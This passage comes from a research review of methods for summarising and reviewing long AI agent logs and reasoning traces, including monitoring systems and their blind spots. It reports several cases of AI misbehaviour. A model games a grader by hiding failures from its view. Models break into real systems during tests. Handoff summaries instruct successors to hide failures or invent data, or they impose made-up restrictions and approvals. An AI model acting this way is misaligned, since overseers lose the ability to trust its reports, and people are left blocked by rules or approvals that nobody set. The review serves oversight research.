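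*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reviewing long test runs, restricts that judgement by fixing the labels in advance. For each family of tests, the evaluators define a set of activities, with help from subject experts where needed. A model then labels every output with one of these activities, and Transect merges neighbouring outputs that share a label. The same labels recur from run to run, so the evaluators can compare runs, which restores part of what workflow modules provide.

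Pilditch and colleagues tried the method on a run in which an agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and merging produced 129 phases. All five labels agreed for 476 outputs (82%) and differed for the other 104. If many of those 104 are next to the 128 boundaries between phases, repeating the labelling could move a large share of the boundaries. Pilditch and colleagues also point out that consistent labels may still be wrong, and that checking them would require labels from independent human experts.

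In a separate set of labels for research activities, only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. Each output could have only one label, so the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or it may have formed them during work that got another label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the activity didn't occur. Similarly, if a phase in the invented log were labelled "test the method", a reader couldn't tell from the label that the agent had also selected its best score.

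### LEDGER's three layers

LEDGER, the system by Kim and colleagues that links claims to evidence, combines three of these units: tool calls, phases and claims. It runs alongside an agent without modifying it. Kim and colleagues tested it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The bottom layer, Trace Records, contains the messages, tool calls, results and session events that the software captured. LEDGER extracts them by fixed rules and keeps an unchanged copy of the transcript. It also records any gaps or unfamiliar entries in the transcript, so that they don't silently disappear.

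The middle layer consists of Evidence Nodes, which represent actions or artefacts. A tool call and its result form one action node because they share an identifier. A message or the start of a turn can also be an action node. Artefact nodes represent items such as files, code changes, plots or tables, which LEDGER identifies from the text of commands and their outputs.

In the top layer, Workflow Nodes group the Evidence Nodes into phases. Each phase has one of six categories: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim. Links lead from each phase to its evidence and then to the original records.

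Within a layer, LEDGER uses six types of link:

| Link | Meaning | Example from the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| frames | a requirement or plan sets the context for later work | the user's instructions frame S1 |
| uses | a step takes an artefact as input | S4 uses D1 |
| produces | a step creates or changes an artefact | S3 produces D1 and D2 |
| informs | a result shapes a later plan or action | D3 informs S5 |
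| checked_by | a later step validates a change or result | none, since no step checks D1 |
| supports | evidence justifies a claim | D5 supports D7 |

Unlike ZOOM, LEDGER gives each artefact its own node, so a reviewer who opens the testing phase can still find D3 and D4. But the reviewer needs a reason to open that phase, and none of LEDGER's six link types marks evidence as counting against a claim. A reviewer who follows the "supports" links back from the report reaches the score of 73.1% but not D3, which is linked only by "informs" to the decision to try more seeds.

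In the first case study, the agent had to clean a file of hourly air-quality measurements and describe how pollution varies over a typical day. Its first script failed because it needed a software package that wasn't installed. The graph linked the error message to the corrections, the successful second run and the checks on the results. A reviewer could follow links from the final claim to the report, the tables and the plot, and from there to the script. The path also included a table of missing values, so the reviewer could see how much data the daily pattern was based on. The corresponding artefact in the invented log is D2.

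In the second study, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points. It then added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The finished code looks like one piece of work, and the final status reports one passing run. LEDGER's graph kept the two stages separate and showed which test had checked which behaviour.

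These sessions show what the graph can contain, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. They acknowledge that everything above the Trace Records is an interpretation. A model groups the records, identifies each phase and draws the links, and the results "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong". The dashboard shows the model's own calls so that a reviewer can tell a mistake in the graph from a mistake by the agent. Kim and colleagues suggest rebuilding the same session several times to see whether the groups and links stay the same, but have not yet done so.

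The problem extends beyond LEDGER. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that linking groups back to the source does not guarantee that repeating the grouping will produce the same boundaries. A workflow's author also chooses boundaries by judgement, but they are then fixed in the workflow's design. When a model groups the log, two reviewers of the same log could see different phases unless they share a stored copy of the grouping.

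### ReasoningLens and types of reasoning

The text a model writes between tool calls can be much longer than the calls themselves, and it has no built-in units. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, divide it by what the model is doing. They distinguish three behaviours that direct the search for a solution from three that carry it out:

| Directing the search | Carrying it out |
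|---|---|
| decomposition: splitting the problem into parts | knowledge retrieval: recalling a fact or using one from the context |
| backtracking: leaving a failed approach and returning to an earlier point | procedural execution: applying a rule or doing a calculation |
| validation: checking a result | state assertion: stating an assumption or finding for later use |

ReasoningLens first cuts the reasoning trace at words that often signal a change of direction, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". A language model then combines neighbouring pieces into larger nodes, each with a role such as "check" or "intermediate answer". Links show whether the reasoning went forward, turned back or checked an earlier result. A reader can open a large node to see the smaller operations inside it.

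Zhang and colleagues tested ReasoningLens on 130 reasoning traces. GPT-5.4 created the reference structures and inserted errors into the text, and people checked the results. Across five models, ReasoningLens gave 75.0% of the matched nodes the right role, and its graphs scored 69.7 out of 100 for similarity to the references. The 75.0% excludes reference nodes that the system failed to match. Even the best model found only 48% of the inserted logical errors, although it found 97% of the safety problems.

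One of the traces concerns the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. ReasoningLens's reference structure groups the trace's 32 passages into eight nodes. Two passages contain inserted errors, but the final answer, 1/4, is correct, so someone who opened only the final node would find nothing wrong.

ReasoningLens covers only part of an agent's log because it handles finished reasoning traces, not the cycle of planning, acting and observing. In the invented log, it could identify S5 as backtracking but would not connect it to the test result that prompted it. *ARBOR* (2026) notes a related limitation in the usual ways of detecting repetition, overthinking and wrong steps, which look at the text itself and don't record how one step depends on another.

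In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) try to recover those dependencies within the reasoning. Their system, ReasonDiag, treats each sentence as a step and sets aside sentences with no checkable claim, such as "This seems reasonable". For each remaining sentence, a language model identifies the earlier sentences it relies on. The unit of grouping is a conclusion with its premises, so a reviewer can trace an error forward to every later sentence that depends on it.

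### Who marks the significant steps

ZOOM relied on a scientist to mark the important modules. No one can mark the steps of an agent's run in advance, because they don't exist yet. A reviewer who marks them afterwards has to read the log first, and reviewers may not agree on what to mark. When Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users how they inspect reasoning traces, some said they looked first at the plan, some at key assumptions or results, and some at repetition that suggested the model was struggling.

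The agent could mark its own steps, but the agent in the invented log has already reported success and might not mark the failed test. Categories can be fixed in advance, as in Transect, but a person or a model must still apply them. This is usually another language model, which can identify the important steps only if the text shows which ones mattered.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether it does. They define a step's importance by how much it changes the chance that the model reaches the answer it eventually gave. If *s* is the text so far and *a* is the next step, then

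*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V* is the probability of reaching that answer from *s*, and *Q* is the probability after adding *a*. To estimate these values, the researchers had the model continue from each point 50 times. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1, in either direction.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second, in very similar words, uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Such consequential steps are rare, making up only 1.8% of steps in the main test. Some responses had none, especially when the researchers added a hint to the question. On a set of moral questions, 58% of ordinary responses had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of responses to questions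 that included an expert's supposed opinion. The other 85% had no consequential steps, but a summary of them would still have to choose some steps to show.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. They scored the models by PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks consequential steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and a perfect model could score only about 0.6 because the importance estimates are noisy. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but the best scored only one-ninth of that maximum.

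Training models for the task helped, mostly when the final answer was wrong. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those responses but only 0.065 to 0.10 when the answer was right. Part of the difference may be because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which makes it easier to find. The reasoning came from small Qwen models working on mathematics, and the largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so a leading model might do better.

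People have trouble with a similar task. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants which steps influenced later ones. Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. For whole agent runs, *Causal Agent Replay* cites a best accuracy of about 14% at finding the responsible step on the Who&When benchmark.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, turned the problem into a direct test of which sentences to keep in a reasoning summary. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning and always kept the last five sentences. Each method then chose between 3 and 20 of the earlier sentences, and the researchers removed the rest. To see what had been lost, they prompted the model for an answer and compared its probabilities for the options with those it gave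 after the full text. They measured the change as

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i* with the full text and *q*ᵢ is its probability with the shortened text. A second measure compared the model's predictions for the next sentence. The test covered 41 questions, with reasoning from 20 to 441 sentences long.

No method did particularly well. When the methods removed only one or two sentences, the choice of sentence made roughly as much difference as removing almost all the earlier reasoning. When asked to choose the most important sentences, GPT-5.2 favoured recent ones and, to a lesser extent, those at the very beginning. Choosing sentences by the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each earlier sentence, favoured recent text even more. This method was the best at predicting the next sentence but often missed an early statement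 of a key result. The most useful single sentence was often at the very start. The researchers had excluded cases where removing the early reasoning made little difference, so the results apply only to reasoning in which the early part matters.

The later version of this work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, reports that human reviewers and leading models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance across its nine tasks.

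Du and colleagues and Ivanova and colleagues both judge importance by the effect on the model's answer, which can differ from importance to a reviewer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would almost certainly have reached the answer anyway. The notice about the 412 dropped rows would also score zero, because the agent ignored it, so even a model that learned to predict these scores perfectly would leave the notice out of the summary.

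## Summaries of summaries written by language models

A language model can shorten a log by reading it and writing a description of it, without building a graph or marking any steps. If the log is too long to read at once, the model can summarise it in pieces and then summarise the summaries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this since October 2024, when it first let customers have Claude operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the method, which they call hierarchical summarisation, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025).

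### How Anthropic's method works

Anthropic already used classifiers, which score one interaction at a time for particular harms. Some harms don't show up in a single interaction. A request to click a button may come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks. Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody trained them to find. The summaries are meant to fill both gaps, in four stages:

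1. A model reads one interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and reduces it to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a set structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's context at once. A model reads a batch, usually from a single user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
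3. The model's instructions define tiers of harm, with examples. The model assigns a tier to an interaction or to a whole pattern of use, and the tier determines what goes to a person for review.
4. The reviewer reads the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

The model is also instructed to flag plainly harmful use that the tiers don't mention. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not explicitly covered. A policy like those in ZOOM or *Workflow Summaries* can't do this, because it acts only on the modules or labels that someone has specified.

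Reviewers draw the random sample only after a usage summary has raised suspicion about a user. The sample can therefore expose a misleading accusation, but it is much less useful for finding harm that the summaries missed, because reviewers don't sample users whose summaries raise no suspicion.

### Later versions and similar systems

By August 2025 Anthropic was also applying the method to potentially harmful hacking, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). In 2026 it used a related method to review the training of its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the system card, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts. Tools running on Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them recursively and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points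 during training. The most notable finding was that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

Summaries can therefore reveal a fairly rare behaviour. But at that rate the sample would have contained a few hundred examples, and researchers needed to notice only some of them. They would have had only one chance to notice a behaviour that occurred once.

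*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses layered summaries for a different reader, an agent that improves the software around a coding agent. A debugging agent examines all the attempts at each of 89 test tasks and writes a report on why they failed or succeeded. A single overview then combines the reports. Each message in the original logs stays available in its own file, so the agent making the improvements can check a report's claims. Each report also includes whether the attempts passed, which is taken from the test rather than the debugging agent's interpretation. The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, but that gain came from the whole process, not the reports alone.

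Transect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool, keeps recorded facts and model judgements in separate layers of one timeline. Software reads some layers directly from the log, such as the operator's messages and sub-agent launches, while models assign the activity labels. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens, but the activity labels covered only the main agent's outputs. A separate label describes each sub-agent's role based on its instructions, which may differ from what it did. A reviewer can trace any label back to the log, but would need a reason to check whether a sub-agent had departed from its instructions.

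### What the 96% and 98% measure

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using real customer activity and internal tests in which staff tried to misuse the model. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (it invented nothing) and completeness (it captured everything important). Sumers and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were at least mostly accurate and 98% at least mostly complete, which they considered sufficient for judging harm.

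This 2025 result is for summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Current models may well write better summaries, but they also produce much longer logs.

The percentages apply only to the first level. Usage summaries are harder to check because their conclusions are more abstract. Sumers and colleagues found them "highly reliable" in practice but gave no comparable rating. They did compare the usage-level harm labels with reviewers' judgements and adjusted the instructions to improve the match. But the reviewers read the summaries first, so they may also have missed harms that the summaries left out.

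### Why a high average can hide rare harm

Suppose 10 of 1,000 interactions are harmful and 98% of the summaries are complete. All 10 harmful interactions could be among the 20 with incomplete summaries, in which case the monitoring system would miss all of them and still score 98%.

This would almost never happen by chance. If the 20 incomplete summaries were spread at random, the probability that they affected none of the 10 harmful interactions would be about 82%. It therefore matters whether summaries fail more often on harmful interactions than on ordinary ones.

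People who misuse a system have a motive to disguise what they are doing, and Anthropic withheld the exact instructions for its summariser to reduce the risk of attacks on it. An agent may also influence what a reader sees. The Opus 4.8 system card describes a case where a grading model could read only the last 400 kilobytes of a transcript. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 stopped writing words such as "failed" and produced a lot of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

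Another case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic checked whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have caught two but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. In that case, the monitor wrongly concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it did not flag the incident. These monitors give a verdict instead of a summary, but a summariser that reads the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

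However, the team that rated the summaries had included deliberate attempts at misuse, so the 98% doesn't come from harmless activity alone. A separate completeness rate for harmful interactions would be more informative, but measuring it takes many examples. If reviewers checked 10 harmful interactions and found all 10 summaries complete, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

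Random sampling isn't much help when cases are this rare. A reviewer who opened 50 of the 1,000 interactions at random would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 10 harmful ones, and a 5% chance if there were only one.

Anthropic found the first three of those break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent had searched for the transcripts to scan and missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff later came across that set, which contained the fourth break-in, while assembling material for an outside investigator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known break-ins again and no other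 incidents of similar severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs. If the first stage wrongly discarded one transcript in a million, it would discard about 480, far more than those seven. Checking that the search finds the known incidents again is useful, but it tests the search only on cases that people had already found.

### How losses compound

When a model writes a summary from another summary, it can't restore what the earlier one left out. *ConCise* (2026) and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) both make this argument with the data processing inequality. If *X* is the log, *S*₁ a summary of it, *S*₂ a summary of *S*₁, and *A* the answer to a question that a reviewer may ask, then

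*I*(*A*; *S*₂) ≤ *I*(*A*; *S*₁) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality gives the direction of the loss but not its size.

In a simple model, each level of summarisation keeps a detail with probability *r*, independently of the other levels, so the probability that the detail remains after *k* levels is *r*ᵏ.

| Chance of keeping a detail at each level | After 1 level | After 2 | After 3 | After 20 |
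|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

A hierarchy needs few levels even for a large collection. If a model can read 300 summaries at once, two levels cover 300 interactions and three cover 90,000. A running summary, which a model rewrites each time it reads something new, preserves much less of the early material. After the model has read 20 pieces, the first has gone through 20 rewrites, so a detail in it would have a 12% chance of surviving even with *r* at 0.9. *ConCise* avoids this by adding each new conclusion to a list and never compressing the earlier ones again.

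In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) had a model read a long document in chunks and then recall twelve facts from it. When the model repeatedly replaced its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it summarised most often. When it kept the original chunks and looked up the relevant one, it recalled about 95%. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the advantage of keeping the originals doesn't depend on a model's size.

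Much stronger models also lose information when they repeatedly summarise summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared 300-character handoff summaries. Some agents wrote theirs from the complete record of all earlier runs, and others from the previous summary and their own run. On the tests with the largest losses, repeated summarising accounted for 70% of the total loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, it accounted for 40%, and summarising once caused as much loss.

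### Why *r*ᵏ is only a rough guide

The 98% from Anthropic's test is the share of whole summaries that people rated at least mostly complete, so it can't be used as *r*, the chance that one particular detail survives. A summary that dropped several minor details could still count towards the 98%, and a different reviewer might need one of those details. The raters were also judging whether a summary was good enough to assess harm, and the same summary could be inadequate for checking a scientific result.

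*r* also varies with the kind of detail. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, and keep general patterns. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* adds rejected options and negations to the list of losses. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of detail, and a model always keeps nine and drops the tenth. Its average *r* is 0.9 at the first level, but nothing more is lost at later levels, so after three levels 90% of the details remain, rather than the 73% the formula predicts. However, a reviewer who needs the tenth kind will not find it in any of the summaries.

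The amount of compression matters too. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites tests from *Facts as First Class Objects* in which one pass shortened a list of 2,000 facts by a factor of 36.7 and made 60% of them irrecoverable. Anthropic's first level can shorten the longest interactions by a factor of several hundred. Most of what it discards is presumably repetitive, unlike a list of facts, so the loss rates aren't directly comparable.

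Whether a detail survives can also depend on its position in the summary. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed one line, about a person's favourite skincare brand, through a running summary with a word limit. Each rewrite moved the line closer to the limit, from word 136 of 340 at session 8 to word 1,164 of 1,255 at session 30. Over the next five sessions every rewrite exceeded the limit, so the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end, and the line disappeared.

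A detail that recurs across many interactions is more likely to appear in at least one summary. If each summary has only a 50% chance of mentioning a suspicious click, the chance that ten independent summaries all omit it is about one in a thousand. Hierarchical summarisation is therefore well suited to detecting click farms, which leave the same evidence in many interactions, and much less suited to detecting a single serious act.

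### Citations as a route back to the source

Anthropic's usage summaries include citations, so a reviewer doesn't have to take them entirely on trust. A reviewer who doubts a statement can open the interaction behind it without going through the summaries in between. The loss of information that builds up over successive rounds of summarising therefore doesn't limit what the reviewer can check, though it still affects what they notice.

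A citation can be real without supporting the statement attached to it. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) extracts evidence from coding agents' logs and uses software to confirm that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text. The software may not confirm that the conclusion drawn from that step is correct.

The link must also lead to what the agent saw. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of a web-browsing agent that sorts products by price and filters them by location. A reviewer who follows the agent's link may get the page without those settings, and would have to recreate the search to check the answer. A link to the stored log avoids this problem if the log recorded the page's contents.

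Citations link statements in a summary to their sources, so an event the summary omits has no citation for a reviewer to follow.

### What free text does not guarantee

If a quotient graph like ZOOM's shows no link between two groups, a reader can conclude that the full record has no link between their members. Software can check this by rebuilding the graph.

Free text doesn't support such conclusions. If a usage summary doesn't mention file deletions, there may have been none, or the model may have left them out. "The user mostly tested login pages" might describe 60% of the interactions or 95%. The sentence might also be wrong, and software can't test it by applying a rule to the log. If the model assigned every interaction to exactly one category and listed the interactions in each, a reviewer could see whether any were missing. That would recover part of the guarantee, although the choice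 of category would still depend on the model's judgement.

An advantage of free text is that it can include information that grouping can't show. A language model's summary of the invented nine-step log could mention the dropped rows, which ZOOM would always hide, but there is no guarantee that it would.

Some systems organise the record with fixed rules and use a language model only for judgement. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, build a graph of an agent's behaviour without calling a language model. Each unit of evidence keeps its original text and its location in the log. Software groups the units into a demand, the agent's actions and its response, then arranges these groups by task. A language model then searches the result for decisions that the user should check.

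The test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The models saw only the log up to that point, and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. Compared with reading the original log, using the graph improved one score for finding the right evidence in all eight models, by between 0.03 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score was still only 0.61. The test didn't compare the graph with a written summary, so it doesn't show which of those works better.

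## What model-written summaries have been found to omit or add

Free text comes with no guarantee, so someone has to compare a summary with its source to find its errors. An omission leaves something out, a distortion changes it, and an invention adds something the source doesn't contain. For the nine-step log of the new training method, leaving out the 412 dropped rows would be an omission. Giving 73.1%, the best of five scores, as the method's usual score would be a distortion. Reporting a further check on fresh data would be an invention.

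Most of the published evidence concerns reasoning summaries and handoff summaries. A reasoning summary is a shorter text that a provider shows in place of a model's reasoning trace. An agent writes a handoff summary when its context (the text it can work with at once) is full, so that its next instance can continue the work. Neither has the same purpose as the summaries that Anthropic's monitoring system writes for reviewers, so error rates for one kind may not apply to another.

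### Levels of access to a model's reasoning

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels at which someone can observe how a model reached an answer. Each step away from the model's computation can lose or distort information.

| Level | What a reviewer can inspect | What may be lost or changed in reaching this level |
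|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | the numbers the model computes as it runs, and how they affect each other | |
| Raw reasoning trace | the text the model writes before its answer | factors that drove the answer but don't appear in the text |
| Processed reasoning trace | a provider's summary, or a filtered version | hedges, backtracking and corrections; the summary may also overstate how coherent the reasoning was, or add unsupported claims |
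| User-facing explanation | the account in an interface or report | accuracy about the process may give way to clarity, company policy or persuasion |

Suppose the agent in the nine-step log had reasoned after its first test that the method might not work, but that a few more seeds could still produce a good score. A reasoning summary might describe this as "running more seeds to check the result". That describes the action correctly but omits the agent's doubt and motive, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the agent was running more seeds just to get a better score.

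Li and colleagues list plausible losses of information in summaries, but they didn't measure these losses. Their experiments used open-weight models and covered only internal computation and raw traces.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) mention two reasons providers don't show raw traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information. But without the traces, outsiders can't check what a developer says about its model's reasoning, or reproduce a published score for how readable or faithful that reasoning is. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified third parties access to the traces.

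Raw traces may also be getting less informative, and a summary can't include reasoning that the model never wrote down. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said that the model could do far more tasks without writing any reasoning.

### What reasoning summaries leave out

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that models' reasoning was more detailed than the summaries providers displayed. A reader may notice a missing topic but is unlikely to notice a missing hedge, because a confident sentence in a summary looks the same whether or not the original reasoning was hedged.

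Simple measures of omission can miss this too. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) concerns summaries from which a model continues its own reasoning, and measures what they keep by source-item recall. Fixed rules extract a set of items *I*(*H*) from the reasoning and a set *I*(*S*) from the summary. Recall is the share of the reasoning's items that are also in the summary:

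recall = |*I*(*H*) ∩ *I*(*S*)| ÷ |*I*(*H*)|.

If the reasoning contains 20 intermediate values and the summary keeps five, recall is 0.25. But if the rules extract only numbers, changing "I think it was 0.7" to "it was 0.7" doesn't lower recall. Recall also doesn't measure what the summary adds.

Model-written summaries are sometimes empty. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) used three prompts to ask GPT-5.4 to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom-of-expression cases. OpenAI doesn't reveal the model's raw reasoning, but it does report how many reasoning tokens it charged for.

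| Prompt | Average reasoning tokens | Share of summaries that were empty |
|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 1,709 | 50% |
| An expert's step-by-step method | 2,016 | 20% |
| A method the model drew from the Court's own guide | 3,550 | 7% |

An empty summary doesn't mean that the model answered without reasoning, because OpenAI charged for thousands of reasoning tokens on those calls too. In these figures, empty summaries were less common when the model reasoned more, but three averages can't establish the cause, and the third prompt also ran at a higher reasoning-effort setting. Raina and colleagues decided not to score any of the summaries, because even those with content might not reflect the reasoning faithfully.

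Missing summaries can also bias a study that relies on them. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the model proposed references for academic papers, and its reasoning summaries were scored for four behaviours, such as considering whether a proposed publication exists. At low reasoning effort 138 observations had no summary, and at high effort 101 had none, although the model produced references in all of them. The study gave each of these observations the lowest score for every behaviour, but warned that these scores don't show the behaviours were absent from the reasoning. If the two groups were about the same size, this rule alone would make the model look less careful at low effort, even if it reasoned the same way at both levels.

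A different test is whether a summary helps someone predict if the model's answer is correct. Algaba, Carlon and colleagues used this test in *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (2026). According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), Algaba and colleagues found that the benefit of summaries and traces changed substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues add that such predictions may rest on how hard the question looks. For a reader who can't see the question, a summary could be useful merely because it shows that the question is hard.

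Predicting whether an answer is correct also differs from checking the reasoning behind it. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to difficult physics problems, of which 154 had the right answer. The reasoning contained an error in 24 of those 154. Most of these errors were harmless, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. A summary that left out the errors in all 24 could still be an excellent guide to which answers were right.

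### Constraints that handoff summaries lose

Agents that work for hours fill their context many times. Each time, a model summarises the history, the software discards most of the original, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do it automatically. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, points out that the next instance reads the summary as its own notes, and that often no person has read it.

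Compaction can remove the rules an agent is supposed to follow. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested agents on constraints that exist only in the context, such as company policies and standing instructions. Agents that had reliably obeyed a constraint broke it once compaction removed it from the context. According to Chen, the model writes the summary to help continue the task, so it gives little weight to a policy that isn't relevant to the next step.

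The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for hard safety norms. This is likely because a model learns general safety norms in training and follows them without a reminder, but can learn a company's approval rules only from the context.

Chen's remedy is to pin the constraints so that they stay in the context through every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test, though Chen reports that it still fails in some conditions. Pinning resembles the bookmarks that scientists added to their workflows, because in both cases a person decides beforehand that an item must stay visible, even if the summarising method would otherwise drop it.

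*Slipstream* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't require anyone to choose the items. While one process writes the summary, the agent keeps working with its full context. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime. If the agent relied on something missing from the summary, such as a file path, the judge returns a diagnosis, and the software corrects the summary before the agent starts using it.

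This tests a summary only against what the agent actually needs over the next few steps. The judge might not detect the omission of a rule that first matters a hundred steps later. The check also would not detect the omission of an artefact that the agent ignored, such as the notice about the 412 dropped rows.

### False approvals and restrictions

Handoff summaries can also contain invented rules. Chu cites two OpenAI reports on summaries that the company's models wrote during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One describes an agent that obeyed restrictions on its task that its previous instance had made up. The other describes summaries with instructions to hide failures, or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that improved grading lowered the rate in later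 training runs.

Chu looked for a milder version of the problem in small open-weight models doing simulated office work, such as merging customer records, publishing reports and changing software settings. Each task came with a ledger listing which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to a named person's approval. At some point the software prompted the agent for a summary, discarded the history and started a successor agent. The successor received the summary and the general instructions, but not the user's original request.

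Software flagged sentences that seemed to conflict with the ledger, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 independently read the flagged summaries. The table below shows how many cases both copies confirmed in runs on held-out tasks.

| | Qwen3-8B (1,044 summaries) | gpt-oss-20b (1,094 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported restriction, such as a requirement for approval that doesn't exist | 13 (1.2%) | 26 (2.4%) |
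| Unsupported authorisation, such as an approval that nobody gave | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates are probably higher, because the copies of Claude read only the summaries that the software had flagged, and two people who checked a sample found more errors than the copies did. Larger models made the same kinds of mistake, at rates of 1.3% and 0.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 1.7% and 0.9% for Qwen3-235B.

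Three of Chu's examples show that an omission or a distortion can produce a false rule just as an invention can.

| In the summary | In the record | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki" | Publishing there needed no approval, and the system had never rejected a request | invention |
| "Obtain explicit approval to publish the release notes" | Publishing there needed no approval, but the system had rejected an earlier request that named the wrong target | distortion |
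| Ben Mehta has approved a change of name | Ben Mehta approved it at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3 | omission |

To test whether these sentences affected the successor, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran the successor four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. On the tasks used to develop the study, removing a false restriction reduced how often the successor asked for confirmation, from 98% of runs to 59%.

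The effect was not statistically significant in the test that Chu had specified in advance, which covered 37 summaries from new tasks. With the original summaries, 126 of 148 runs included a request for confirmation, against 119 with the filler (*p* = 0.58). A follow-up on fresh versions of the tasks found a small effect (121 against 106 of 156 runs, *p* = 0.027), but it was no longer significant when Chu left out one model's runs on a single task template.

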